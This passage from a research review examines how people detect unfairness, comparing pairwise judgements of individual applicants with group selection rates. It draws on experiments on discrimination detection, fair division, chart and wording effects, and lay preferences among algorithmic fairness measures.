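A reviewer who draws 20 of the 200 pairs at random will find 3.6 unequal ones on average, and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. It is much harder to see whether the unequal pairs favour men or women overall. Most of them will favour the man in only 52% of such samples. Most will favour the woman in 27%, and they will split evenly in 21%. The reviewer would have to look at about 140 of the 200 pairs to have a 90% chance of seeing that men are favoured more often.

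Drawing 20 pairs from all 1,225 would be even worse. Only about three would be like-for-like, and more than half the time, none of those would have unequal outcomes.

The pairs also overlap, so they look like more evidence than they are. The surplus of six pairs favouring men comes entirely from the one unqualified man the firm hired, who forms a pair with each of the six unqualified women. A reviewer who saw three of these pairs might report one odd hiring decision as three cases of favouritism.

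An unequal pair also doesn't show that sex was the reason, because the firm treated equally qualified people of the same sex differently too. It hired only one of the two in 97 of the 401 such pairs (24%), compared with 18% of the like-for-like pairs of a man and a woman. Someone who looks only at pairs of a man and a woman can't notice this.

Checking every like-for-like pair would settle the direction, but it would amount to comparing selection rates. Suppose a firm hires a share p of m men and a share q of w women, all equally qualified. It hires only the man in mp × w(1 − q) pairs and only the woman in m(1 − p) × wq pairs. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves

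mw(p − q)

This is the number of pairs multiplied by the gap in selection rates. For the qualified applicants it is 80 × (75% − 75%), or 0, and for the unqualified ones it is 120 × (5% − 0%), or 6. Tallying every pair is therefore a slow way to check equalised odds.

Comparing pairs of people is better for finding an example of unequal treatment than for ruling it out. One clear case is enough to justify asking the firm for an explanation, but a series of pairs with equal outcomes is only weak evidence that the firm treats everyone equally. If only two of the 200 pairs had unequal outcomes, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would miss both 81% of the time.

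### One individual score for everybody

An employer can avoid sampling by calculating a consistency score from all 50 results. Suppose two applicants count as neighbours if both are qualified or both are unqualified. A qualified applicant who got a job has 23 neighbours, of whom the firm rejected six, so their discrepancy is 6/23. The average discrepancy across all 50 people is about 23%, and subtracting it from 100% gives a consistency score of 77%.

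This figure is no easier to interpret than a selection rate. The firm had 24 qualified applicants who were identical on paper and hired 18 of them. Any way of choosing those 18, including a fair lottery, would have produced the same score, however low it may sound.

The consistency score also doesn't depend on the sex of the people rejected. The firm rejected five qualified men and one qualified woman. If it had instead rejected two qualified men and all four qualified women, it would have hired no women, and the score would still be 77%.

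### Experiments on effort in fair division

Economists and computer scientists who study fair division ask how to share out goods among people who value them differently. Two of their standard rules differ in how many comparisons they require. Write v for the value that person i places on a set of goods, Aᵢ for the goods person i receives, and M for all the goods together:

- Envy-freeness: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aₕ) for every other person h
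- Proportionality: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n

A division among n people is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, and proportional if everybody gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. Checking envy-freeness takes n(n − 1) comparisons, while checking proportionality takes n. With four people, that means 12 comparisons versus 4, and with 50 people, 2,450 versus 50.

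*Hide, Not Seek* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2023) measured how much effort people spend on such judgements. In the study, 360 online workers each played a pirate whose captain had divided treasure among the crew. They saw what each item was worth to them and decided 12 times whether to keep their own box or swap it for another pirate's. Two thirds of them saw every item. For the other third, up to two items were missing from the boxes they could see, and they had to consider whether another pirate had received and hidden a missing item or it had been lost at sea.

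Participants took longer on the version with hidden items and rated it much harder, by more than 0.7 standard deviations. Within that version, they took longer when two items were missing than when none were, though this effect was small.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of the number of people. There were always nine or ten items, divided among three or five pirates. Hosseini and colleagues compared the versions at each crew size but did not test whether participants took longer with five pirates than with three. Participants also always saw the larger crews last, after they had had more practice. There is one hint that crew size matters. The two versions without hidden items took about equally long with three pirates, but one took reliably longer than the other with five.

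Hiding items also made people less likely to act on unfairness. When another pirate's box really was worth more, participants with hidden items swapped about a third as often as participants in one of the full-information versions. A job applicant who does not know how most others fared is in a similar position.

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules directly by asking 150 people to judge divisions of ten items among four pirates. Some said whether their own share was acceptable, which matches the idea of a minimum share. Others said whether they wanted to swap, which requires comparing their share with three others.

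People evidently answered the question they were asked. The best predictor of whether they found a share acceptable was usually its fraction of the total value, and the best predictor of whether they would swap was how much they could gain. They were also much more likely to accept a share than to keep it when offered a swap. But neither response times nor difficulty ratings differed reliably between the two questions. Seeing the other pirates' shares did not reliably add effort either.

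Learning how much the other pirates valued each share did tend to add effort. Participants took longer to answer both questions, though they rated only the question about acceptability as more difficult. One participant wrote of having to think about "how much weight to put on each factor".

This is weak evidence that comparing people takes no more effort than checking a share against a minimum. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The screen also displayed the total value of every share, so participants only had to compare three or four numbers. In both experiments people judged what they themselves had received, whereas a fairness reviewer judges how a firm treated others.

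### Discrimination that arrives one case at a time

Managers usually see one pay rise or promotion at a time, often weeks apart. In the 1980s, psychologists began testing whether people notice discrimination when they see the evidence this way. Faye Crosby and colleagues published a study of the format of such evidence in 1986. Cordova (1992) compared aggregate data with data presented in sequence in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*.

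Gilbert's University of Michigan news article, *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes the design of several of these experiments. Students read about an invented company with sex discrimination in all ten of its departments. Half saw the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and the other half saw the same data one department at a time. The students who saw the single table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

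Crosby and Konrad (2002) report in *Affirmative action in employment* that participants in this line of research included business students, and that people with liberal attitudes were no better at detecting the unfairness. They conclude that even fair-minded managers need to collect comparative data systematically. Their summary gives the direction of the result but not its size.

These experiments measured accuracy, and their results count against relying on case-by-case review. But they did not compare an individual question with a group question. Everyone was looking for the same discrimination, and the table showed ten departments side by side without necessarily reducing them to one rate for each sex. A student could have used it to make ten small comparisons at a glance. The advantage may therefore come from seeing many cases at once, which would help people who judge pairs as well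 as those who judge rates.

Rutte and colleagues (1994), in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, studied which kinds of unfairness people can see within a single department. Participants received data on the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an invented company. They easily detected unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned less. They found it harder to detect when the better-qualified sex earned more, but not by enough.

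An invented example shows why the second kind is difficult.

| Department | Women's qualification score | Men's qualification score | Women's salary | Men's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | $28,000 | $30,000 |
| B | 8 | 5 | $31,000 | $30,000 |
| C | 5 | 8 | $30,000 | $36,000 |

A reader can see from Department A alone that its ranking is the wrong way round. Departments B and C each look reasonable, since the better-qualified sex earns more in both. Only by comparing B with C will a reader notice that the company pays $36,000 to men with a score of 8 and $31,000 to women with the same score.

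The result for reversed rankings supports the conjecture that small comparisons are easy, at least when readers can tell who should have come out ahead without doing arithmetic. The result for subtler underpayment shows that small comparisons can also be hard. A reader who has only department B must know what three extra points are worth, and can't learn that from the department.

Participants also thought the discrimination was more unfair when it disadvantaged women than when it disadvantaged men. In *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, Rutte and Messick (1996) ran two more experiments on ten-department companies. The amount of information and its format both affected how fair people thought the salaries were, and men and women judged the salaries differently.

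### Ability to detect and readiness to suspect

If a company discriminates in every department, a participant who suspects every company will get the right answer without reading the data. So a good test also has to include fair decisions. Jakob and colleagues had participants flag possibly biased decisions about pay rises. They point out that most earlier studies showed people only a few scenarios, often just one, and rarely included any without discrimination.

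They used signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people detect faint sounds. It separates two things that affect a person's answers. Sensitivity is the ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones. Response bias is how readily the person concludes that a decision is biased, whatever the evidence. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

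where H is the share of biased decisions the person flags, F is the share of fair decisions they flag by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity. A higher c means that the person needs more evidence before flagging anything.

Suppose two reviewers each check 100 decisions, of which ten are biased.

| | Biased decisions flagged | Fair decisions flagged | d′ | c |
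|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second reviewer | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The two reviewers are equally good at telling biased decisions from fair ones. The first catches more of the bias because they are quicker to suspect it, which also leads them to flag twice as many fair decisions.

Across five studies, Jakob and colleagues found that stereotypes about who suffers discrimination at work affected response bias. Participants more readily attributed an unfair outcome to discrimination when the case fitted the stereotype. Whether the decision harmed someone by denying them a pay rise had a large effect on response bias but only a small one on sensitivity. In a pilot study, men were unexpectedly better than women at telling biased decisions from fair ones.

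In an earlier version of the paper, Jakob and colleagues concluded that response bias is generally easier to change than sensitivity, which makes it harder to reduce discrimination through training that raises awareness. If training only made reviewers more suspicious, they would catch more biased decisions but also accuse more supervisors who had decided fairly.

This matters when an employer adds up the results of many individual reviews. Suppose supervisors wrongly refuse pay rises to men and women equally often. Reviewers who expect women to be the victims will flag more of the women's cases, and the total will make the supervisors look biased against women when they are not. Reviewing more cases would not correct this, because the same expectation affects every judgement.

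Participants in these studies had an explicit rule for who deserved a rise, so they could identify an unjust decision from one employee's scores. An unjust decision is not necessarily discrimination, which Jakob and colleagues define as unjust treatment because of a person's group. They give the example of a civil servant who is unfriendly to an immigrant. An onlooker who has not seen how the civil servant treats other people cannot tell whether the immigrant's origin had anything to do with it.

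### When totals mislead

Totals can also mislead. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and about 35% of the women. Most of the gap disappeared when statisticians looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the total, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

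A simplified version with two departments shows a complete reversal.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Department 2 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 75 of 120 (62.5%) |
| Both together | 98 of 136 (72%) | 89 of 136 (65%) |

Women are admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because most women applied to the department that is harder to get into. Each group's overall rate is the average of its rates in the two departments, weighted by the share of the group that applied to each. This is 16/136 × 87.5% + 120/136 × 62.5%, or 65%, for women and 100/136 × 80% + 36/136 × 50%, or 72%, for men.

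Comparing pairs avoids the paradox only if the reviewer matches people on the right facts. Among pairs of a man and a woman who applied to the same department and had different results, the woman was accepted in 1,630 and the man in 970. Among all man-woman pairs with different results, regardless of department, the man was accepted in 4,606 and the woman in 3,382. Pairs will therefore mislead a reviewer who ignores the department, just as the totals would. But a person looking at two applications will probably notice that they went to different departments, which the totals don't show.

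People are also poor at estimating an overall average when scores are split into groups. In *The Will Rogers Illusion in Judgments about Social Groups* (1993), participants saw 12 scores, such as payments, divided into two groups. They estimated the average of each group, then the average of all 12 scores. Their overall estimates were higher when the scores were split into the three highest and the nine lowest than when they were split into the nine highest and the three lowest.

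This would happen if people averaged the two group averages without weighting them by size. With scores of 1 to 12, the first division gives group averages of 11 and 5, whose midpoint is 8. The second gives 8 and 2, whose midpoint is 5. The true average is 6.5 either way. A reader who averaged the two departments' acceptance rates this way would estimate 75% for women and 65% for men, and would be astonished by the real totals. The illusion reversed when participants estimated the overall average first.

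The department figures show that neither department accepted women at a lower rate than men, but they do not settle whether the university was fair. Counts of accepted and rejected applicants cannot show why the department that most women wanted to join had so few places, or why so few women applied to the other one.

### What people infer from the few peers they see

Most people who wonder whether an employer treated them fairly know how a few friends and colleagues fared, but they don't have a table or a random sample of pairs. *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (Charpentier, 2025) models mathematically what they would conclude from those few cases alone. In the model, people think a decision was fair if their own outcome is at least as good as their contacts' average.

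For a hiring decision this rule is very simple. People who got a job always think the process was fair, and people who did not think so only if none of their contacts got one either. If a firm hires a share r of the applicants and each applicant knows d others at random, the share who think it fair is

r + (1 − r)^(d + 1)

Suppose the firm hires 38% of the men and 38% of the women, so demographic parity holds. If each woman knows one other applicant, 76% of the women will think the process fair. If each man knows five, only 44% of the men will think so. The gap arises only because the men are more likely to know someone who was hired.

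Who people know matters as well as how many. Imagine five applicants, one of whom got the job and knows all the others, while the other four know only that person. The firm hired 20% of the applicants, yet each of the four rejected people sees that everyone they know was hired. Charpentier connects this to the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. Counting each person once for every contact they have changes the average outcome by

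Cov(d, h) / E[d]

where Cov(d, h) measures how far well-connected people get better outcomes and E[d] is the average number of contacts. In the example this adds 30 percentage points to the true rate of 20%.

Charpentier also argues that men and women can disagree about how fair a system is, even under demographic parity, because people tend to know others of their own group. But according to a remark in the paper, the main effect of knowing mostly one's own group cancels out when the groups' selection rates are equal. A difference in perceived fairness then needs some further cause, such as better-connected people getting better outcomes.

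As people learn about more of the other applicants, the share of each group who think the process is fair approaches that group's selection rate. Charpentier calls this perceived fairness converging to objective fairness. The gap between the two groups' views then equals the gap between their selection rates, but no individual has become a better judge, because everyone hired is satisfied and everyone rejected is dissatisfied. The model has not been tested on people, and it leaves out qualifications, which real applicants would surely consider.

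There is evidence that people compare themselves mainly with others like them. *Perceiving Subtle Sexism* (Brake, 2007), a review of psychological research for lawyers, reports that working women tend to compare themselves with other working women. In one study, people set their own pay for a task without knowing the usual rate, and women paid themselves 61% of what men paid themselves. In a follow-up, men and women received the same pay and chose how long to work for it, and the women worked a third longer. Brake argues that comparing themselves with other women lowers women's sense of what they are entitled to.

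Such comparisons can hide discrimination from the people it affects. Gilbert describes research Crosby led in the 1980s with 182 men and 163 women of similar age, education and type of job. The women earned significantly less, and most of them recognised sex discrimination as a serious social problem, but only 13 felt that both they and women in general were getting less than they should. Women who compared themselves with groups made up mostly of men were more likely to feel discriminated against. If a company pays all its men $30,000 and all its women $25,000 for the same work, a woman who knows only other women's salaries will see no difference between her pay and theirs.

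## How tables, charts and wording change fairness judgements

The invented firm could publish its hiring record as a list of 50 people, a table, a chart with two bars or a sentence. A clear presentation may help readers detect a disparity they would otherwise miss. The presentation may also change how they judge a disparity they can already see, for instance by making it look large or labelling it unfair.

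Detecting a gap in hiring rates is the only part of a fairness judgement that has a right answer. If a bar chart helps more readers see that the firm hired men at a higher rate than women, it has made them more accurate. A chart that leads more readers to call the gap acceptable has changed their opinion, and nobody can tell from the hiring figures whether the new opinion is better.

### What people see at a glance

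People can judge some properties of a set without inspecting each member, which psychologists call ensemble perception. After a brief look at a group of circles, they can estimate the average size even if they cannot say whether a particular circle was there. They can also tell without counting which of two colours is more common among many dots, provided the numbers are not too close. This is easy with 20 dots of one colour and 10 of the other, but people are close to guessing when the 10 becomes 19.

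A picture could therefore spare people the sorting and counting that make selection rates slow to work out from a list, but only if it shows all the applicants. Suppose the firm draws its 19 hires as dots, blue for men and orange for women. Readers will see at once that most of the dots are blue, but this shows them only the composition share. To show selection rates, the firm would have to draw all 50 applicants, with a separate panel for each sex, and fill in the dots of the people it hired, so that readers could compare how full the panels look. Even then, the men's panel contains 16 filled dots and the women's only three, so readers who compare the amount of ink instead of the proportion of dots filled will commit denominator neglect, even though the chart shows no numbers.

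### Choosing the fairer of two rankings

Alkhathlan, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings*, measured how small a disparity people can see in a picture. Their 224 American participants chose the fairer of two rankings shown side by side. Each candidate appeared only as a yellow or purple bar, to keep beliefs about real groups out of the judgement. Participants saw no scores and could not rate the two rankings as equally fair.

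Each participant made 194 such choices, all between lists of the same length (20 or 100 candidates) and scored by the same one of two measures. The researchers report 173,824 choices in total, but they multiplied 224 people by the 776 pairs in all four versions of the study. Each person completed only one version, so the total should be 43,456.

One of the measures, attribute rank parity (ARP), compares every member of group A with every member of group B. For two groups it is

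ARP = | share of pairs in which A ranks higher − share in which B ranks higher |

A score of 0 means that neither group tends to rank above the other, and 1 means that everyone in one group ranks above everyone in the other. The alternative, known as NDKL, compares the mix of groups in the top place, the top two, the top three and so on with the mix in the whole list:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σᵢ d(Dᵢ, D) / log₂(i + 1)

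Here Dᵢ is the mix in the top i places, D is the mix in the whole list, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives the top of the list the most weight, and Z is the sum of the weights. Three invented rankings of three women (W) and three men (M) show how the measures differ.

| Ranking, top place first | ARP | NDKL |
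|---|---|---|
| W M W M W M | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| M M W W W M | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| M M M W W W | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In both of the top two rows, one sex wins six of the nine comparisons, so ARP is the same. NDKL is higher when men hold both of the top places. (These NDKL scores use logarithms to base 2. Alkhathlan and colleagues give the ranking in the bottom row a score of 1.0, so they may have rescaled the measure.)

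The researchers then estimated the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference between two displays that people can reliably detect. Guessing between two options is right half the time, and researchers often set the threshold at 75% correct. The table gives some thresholds, which depend on how unfair the baseline ranking was.

| Score of the baseline ranking | ARP, 20 candidates | ARP, 100 candidates | NDKL, 20 candidates | NDKL, 100 candidates |
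|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (fair) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 (unfair) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the groups are equal in size, ARP also equals the gap between their average positions divided by the largest possible gap. For 100 candidates, the largest possible gap is 50 places, so a threshold of 0.10 means people could tell a balanced list from one in which yellow candidates ranked an average of five places above purple ones. With 20 candidates, they needed a gap of about four places out of a possible ten.

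People were generally more precise with the longer lists, which the researchers attribute to denser clusters of colour. Comparing applicants pair by pair, by contrast, takes far more work as their number grows. A typical session lasted about 23 minutes, including the instructions and a closing survey, so participants spent at most about seven seconds on each choice.

Participants' choices agreed better with ARP than with NDKL. Ensemble perception may explain this, since average position is the kind of property people can take in at a glance. Many participants said they looked for an even spread of colours or avoided long runs of one colour. One, who had ranked employees at Microsoft, checked only the top and bottom of each list for clusters. Another imagined scales pivoting between the tenth and eleventh rows. Applied to one colour, that method compares average positions, as ARP does, but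 the researchers were scoring this person's answers by NDKL.

An answer counted as correct in this experiment if it matched the measure, so a high threshold does not always mean that people failed to see a difference. In one pair of short lists, the rankings had NDKL scores of 0.4 and 0.8, and only 21% of participants chose the 0.4 ranking as fairer, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Most participants evidently saw a difference but thought the list with the worse NDKL score was fairer.

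Some of the thresholds are also rough. With short lists, 89% of participants preferred a perfectly balanced ranking to one with an ARP of 0.06, although the estimated threshold at that level is 0.39. So accuracy cannot have risen with the size of the difference as steadily as the researchers' statistical model assumes.

The task was easier than judging a real ranking because each colour made up exactly half of every list. Participants could look for an even mix and be right. Hsee and Li found that people often expect an equal split whatever the pool, a habit that would have helped here. In a list of 40 men and 10 women, a ranking would do best on both measures with about four men to every woman throughout, but a person looking for an even mix might pick one with ten men and all ten women in the top 20. Participants had also completed 12 practice rounds, with feedback based on the measure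 that would later decide their score. They saw only colours, so they did not have to consider who was qualified.

### Dot plots, flagged figures and printed values

Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, tried to use the same visual ability to audit salary data. They divided employees into four clusters by age and experience, then plotted the men and women in each cluster as dots of two colours, without labels or numbers on the axes. Students and colleagues, who thought they were playing "Spot the Difference", said whether the two colours looked different. They reported a difference more readily when the question mentioned a difference than when it asked whether the groups looked similar.

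The pilot is weak evidence that people can detect bias this way. Men's and women's salaries differed significantly in only one of the four clusters (p = 0.036), which participants had often flagged. Even if salaries did not differ in any cluster, four tests would produce at least one significant difference 19% of the time. The researchers do not report how many people took part or what share of them flagged each cluster. The eight average salaries they report are also identical, to the cent, to eight figures they label elsewhere as prediction errors, so at least one of the two tables is wrong.

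An organisation can also use software to detect possible biases and ask people to review the results. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 16 machine-learning specialists were given two reports on systems that rated employees. Each report contained ten performance figures for every combination of sex and ethnicity, and the software had flagged 12 figures as possible biases. One report showed all the figures and highlighted the flagged ones. The other listed only those 12, and readers had to click to see the rest.

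Participants marked the figures they wanted to investigate further, including an average of 2.25 unflagged figures in the highlighted report and 0.56 in the list. They marked similar numbers of flagged figures (7.3 and 8.2), and the time they took did not differ reliably (7.7 and 6.6 minutes), although a study of 16 people could easily miss a real difference.

The figures that participants overlooked in the list could have mattered. Some people had marked unflagged figures because the values were extreme, or because wrongly rating someone as a poor performer seemed especially harmful. The software flagged any difference with a p-value below 0.05, so it would flag about one comparison in 20 even if a system treated every group alike, and it could miss a large gap in a small group. Lay people might rely on the list even more than these participants, who knew enough to question it.

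Chart design also affects how well people detect bias in single decisions. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied charts that explain one loan decision by showing how much each fact about the applicant counted. In experiments with 818 people without expertise in machine learning, participants detected bias more accurately when a chart stated values explicitly, although the effect was small (d = 0.22, about a fifth of a standard deviation). People who understood a biased system better also trusted it less, largely because they noticed the bias.

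The same experiments show that a different display can change people's judgement of the same system. Redesigning a chart so that people perceived less bias raised their trust by about 0.19 standard deviations, while making the system less biased raised it by 0.44. A firm could therefore gain almost half as much trust by redesigning the chart as by reducing the system's bias.

### Text, charts and warnings

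In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 Americans which facts an algorithm should use to predict whether defendants would reoffend or borrowers would repay. They analysed the answers of 75. Some participants read a short text summarising the data in three categories, and others saw a scatterplot of the same data.

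Showing text instead of a scatterplot made people more accepting of some inputs and less accepting of others. For loans, the researchers' estimates imply that the odds of accepting age as an input were 0.44 times as high with text as with a scatterplot, while the odds of accepting the loan amount were 2.2 times as high. Women rated the fairness of the inputs at 53 out of 100, compared with 65 for men.

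Whether it is fair to consider a borrower's age is a matter of opinion, so neither display can be said to have made people more accurate. The displays also differed in complexity as much as in format, since the text was a simple summary and the chart was crowded. Participants leaned towards feeling confident with every version except the most complex, which split the scatterplot by outcome. One participant called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". Completion times did not differ reliably between the versions.

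In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between fairness and higher average returns. In each round, participants decided which of two automated investors to trust. The fair one earned the same return for men and women, while the biased one earned more on average but favoured one sex. For example, the fair investor might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants' choices did not affect their pay.

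| Experiment | What participants saw | Share of choices for the fair investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,326 people) | Text | 49.8% |
| | Bar chart | 34.8% |
| 2 (410 people) | Text, in eight phrasings | 41.0% |
| | Bar chart, in four styles | 42.7% |
| 3 (209 people) | Bar chart without a warning | 38.0% |
| | Bar chart with a warning on the biased investor | 54.2% |
| | Bar chart with a warning on the fair investor | 25.4% |

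The researchers think that in Experiment 1, printed numbers made it easier to subtract one return from the other, while bar charts drew attention to the tallest bar. If so, the numbers helped people notice the bias. But participants could also have noticed the bias and still preferred the higher return. People who scored higher on a test of quantitative reasoning chose the fair investor less often, so that choice doesn't show that someone read the figures better.

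The advantage of text disappeared in Experiment 2, which used only two levels of bias. Gaba and colleagues argue that these results are not comparable with those of Experiment 1, which covered a much wider range of returns. But if the effect depends on which returns people see, designers cannot count on text to make them favour fairness. The small lead for bar charts is also unconvincing. The researchers tested its significance by treating thousands of computer-generated resamples of the 410 participants' answers as separate observations, which can make a trivial difference look reliable.

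The warnings in Experiment 3 had larger effects. A label above one investor read, "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". The label raised the share of choices for the fair investor by 16 percentage points when it was true, but lowered that share by 13 points when it was false, even though the bars beneath it showed equal returns for men and women. A warning can therefore draw attention to a real disparity, but it can also lead people to disregard a chart that shows none.

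In Experiment 1, women chose the fair investor more often than men did (48.7% against 35.9%), but self-interest made a bigger difference. Among people investing for themselves, 68.5% of women and 49.6% of men chose the fair investor when the other investor disadvantaged their own sex, compared with 26.1% and 17.3% when the other investor favoured it. Someone reviewing a firm's hiring usually has no such stake, so the closest comparison is with participants who invested for a client whose sex they did not know. In that group, 50.0% of women and 38.4% of men chose the fair investor.

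### Wording the question

A firm can report the same gap as hiring rates or rejection rates. The invented firm hired 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so it rejected 60% of the men and 70% of the women. The gap is ten percentage points either way, but the women's hiring rate is a quarter lower than the men's, while their rejection rate is only a sixth higher. The firm could therefore make the gap look smaller by reporting rejection rates.

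A question about two individuals can also be worded as giving something or taking it away. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) tested both wordings with 747 American online workers. Each participant saw ten pairs of invented people, with details such as age, occupation, health and criminal record, and chose who should receive a service or who should lose it. The services were housing, help with college fees, pain relief and a life-saving treatment. Some participants were asked which choice was "most fair", while others saw a question that did not mention fairness.

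For each service, the researchers tested whether each change of wording altered the influence of the personal details. Only three of the eight tests showed an effect, all for the less serious services. Asking about giving instead of taking away mattered for college fees and pain relief, and mentioning fairness mattered for college fees. Chance alone would produce three or more such results less than 1% of the time, so wording probably had some influence. But its effects followed no clear pattern. Mentioning fairness made people more likely to help parents, nurses and janitors, and less likely to help bankers and 40-year-olds.

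These choices between individuals seem steadier than the verdicts on employers in Hsee and Li's experiments. One reason may be that Hannan and colleagues always showed participants both people. Their participants also decided who deserved help, rather than judging whether someone else had treated two similar people alike.

People could mostly say which details had guided their choices, except that they rated health as more important than their choices implied, particularly for the life-saving treatment. A reviewer may therefore sincerely give an inaccurate explanation of a decision about two applicants.

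### Sorting a range into two bins

Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, found that people tend to simplify a range of values by sorting it into two categories, then comparing how many fall into each. In one of their six studies, 605 people read 17 claims on a topic, such as that a drug made hunger twice as likely or four times less likely. Participants' overall impressions followed what the researchers call an imbalance score:

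imbalance = number of claims on one side − number of claims on the other

This score ignores how strong each claim is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* reports the same tendency with bar charts, pie charts, dot plots and verbal descriptions, and in judgements of menu prices and factory emissions.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with hiring figures, though none of these studies concerned discrimination. Suppose women's selection rate is one percentage point below men's in three of a firm's five departments and 20 points above in the other two. A reader who counts departments will conclude that the firm slightly favours men, by three to two, but the average gap across the departments is 7.4 points in favour of women.

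A dashboard that colours group parity ratios below 0.8 red and the rest green makes 0.79 and 0.81 look like opposites, while 0.81 and 0.99 look the same. Case-by-case review can have the same problem. A reviewer who labels each pair of borrowers "alike" or "not alike" will count a $10 difference in the interest they pay the same as a $1,000 difference.

### How far a good display helps with group parity

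The invented firm could draw its 40 male and 10 female applicants in separate panels, shade the ones it hired, and print "16 of 40 men (40%)" and "3 of 10 women (30%)" underneath. Readers would then only have to compare 40% with 30%, without sorting, counting, choosing a denominator or dividing. A good display therefore removes nearly all of the disadvantage that arithmetic creates for demographic parity.

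A chart can show that two groups of applicants are selected at different rates, but readers still have to decide whether those are the right rates to compare. An equally clear chart of only the qualified applicants might show no gap. Readers who see both charts need to understand the difference between demographic parity and equal opportunity, which many of Saha and colleagues' participants struggled with. Plain labels, like those Shen and colleagues put on their confusion matrices, help people find a number but do not explain which number to use when judging fairness.

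Survey designers often simplify questions by leaving information out. In the cancer survey by Tong and colleagues, participants saw how accurate a system was for each race but not how common cancer was. The researchers feared that cancer rates would confuse people, who would have to realise that a system that never predicts cancer is highly accurate when cancer is rare. Leaving the rates out made the questions easier to read, but participants could not tell whether a difference in accuracy came from a difference in how common the disease was.

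A display can also help people judge individual fairness by finding two similar applicants, placing them side by side and highlighting their differences. It cannot show whether those differences justify different treatment. Even with good displays, people must still judge what matters for both individual fairness and group parity, and the remaining difference in difficulty may be small. None of these experiments compared the two questions using the best display for each. Comparing responses to a neatly matched pair of applicants with responses to a raw table of counts would exaggerate the advantage of the individual question, because much of the difficulty in judging group parity would come from the table.

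## Studies that show the same people individual and group information

A few research teams have shown the same people both individual and group information and recorded which they preferred or relied on. None measured whether people judged one kind more accurately, so the results mostly concern preference. People might prefer one kind because it is easier to use, or for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

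### Eighteen people choose among eight measures

Luo and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison. They asked 18 people without a background in AI to choose fairness measures for a system that predicts whether loan applicants are good or bad credit risks. Each participant spent an hour with an interactive tool that explained six group measures and two individual ones. The tool calculated every score, showed the results in simple charts and let participants click through to the applicants included in a figure. Participants thought aloud while using it, then ranked their three favourite measures.

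| Measure | What it requires | First choices | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates across groups among people who share a relevant fact, such as their type of job | 7 | 15 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same prediction if the person had belonged to another group | 6 | 8 |
| Consistency score | The same prediction as the five most similar people | 5 | 10 |
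| Equalised odds | Equal selection rates among good risks and among bad risks | 1 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal selection rates among good risks | 1 | 7 |
| Predictive equality | Equal selection rates among bad risks | 0 | 3 |
| Outcome test | An equal share of good risks among the people selected | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | 0 | 2 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people put both individual measures first. Nine of the 18 people put an individual measure first. If everyone had picked at random from the eight measures, four or five people would have done so on average, and the chance of nine or more would have been only about 2%. Nobody put demographic parity first, which is less remarkable because it would happen by chance 9% of the time.

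Conditional statistical parity compares the hiring rates of men and women who share a fact on their application, such as experience. Suppose 24 of the invented firm's 40 male applicants and 2 of its 10 female applicants have done a similar job before. The firm hired 12 of those 24 men and 1 of those 2 women, which is 50% of each group. It also hired 4 of the 16 inexperienced men and 2 of the 8 inexperienced women, which is 25% of each. Conditional statistical parity therefore holds for experience, even though the firm hired 40% of all the men and 30% of all the women. Equal opportunity is similar, but it compares people who turned out to be qualified.

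The more facts a user holds constant when applying conditional statistical parity, the closer it comes to comparing pairs of similar people. Participants who chose it therefore wanted something similar to those who chose individual fairness, and most wanted both. Fifteen of the 18 ranked conditional statistical parity in their top three, and 15 ranked at least one individual measure there. Demographic parity is the only one of the eight measures that uses nothing except people's group and the decision they received.

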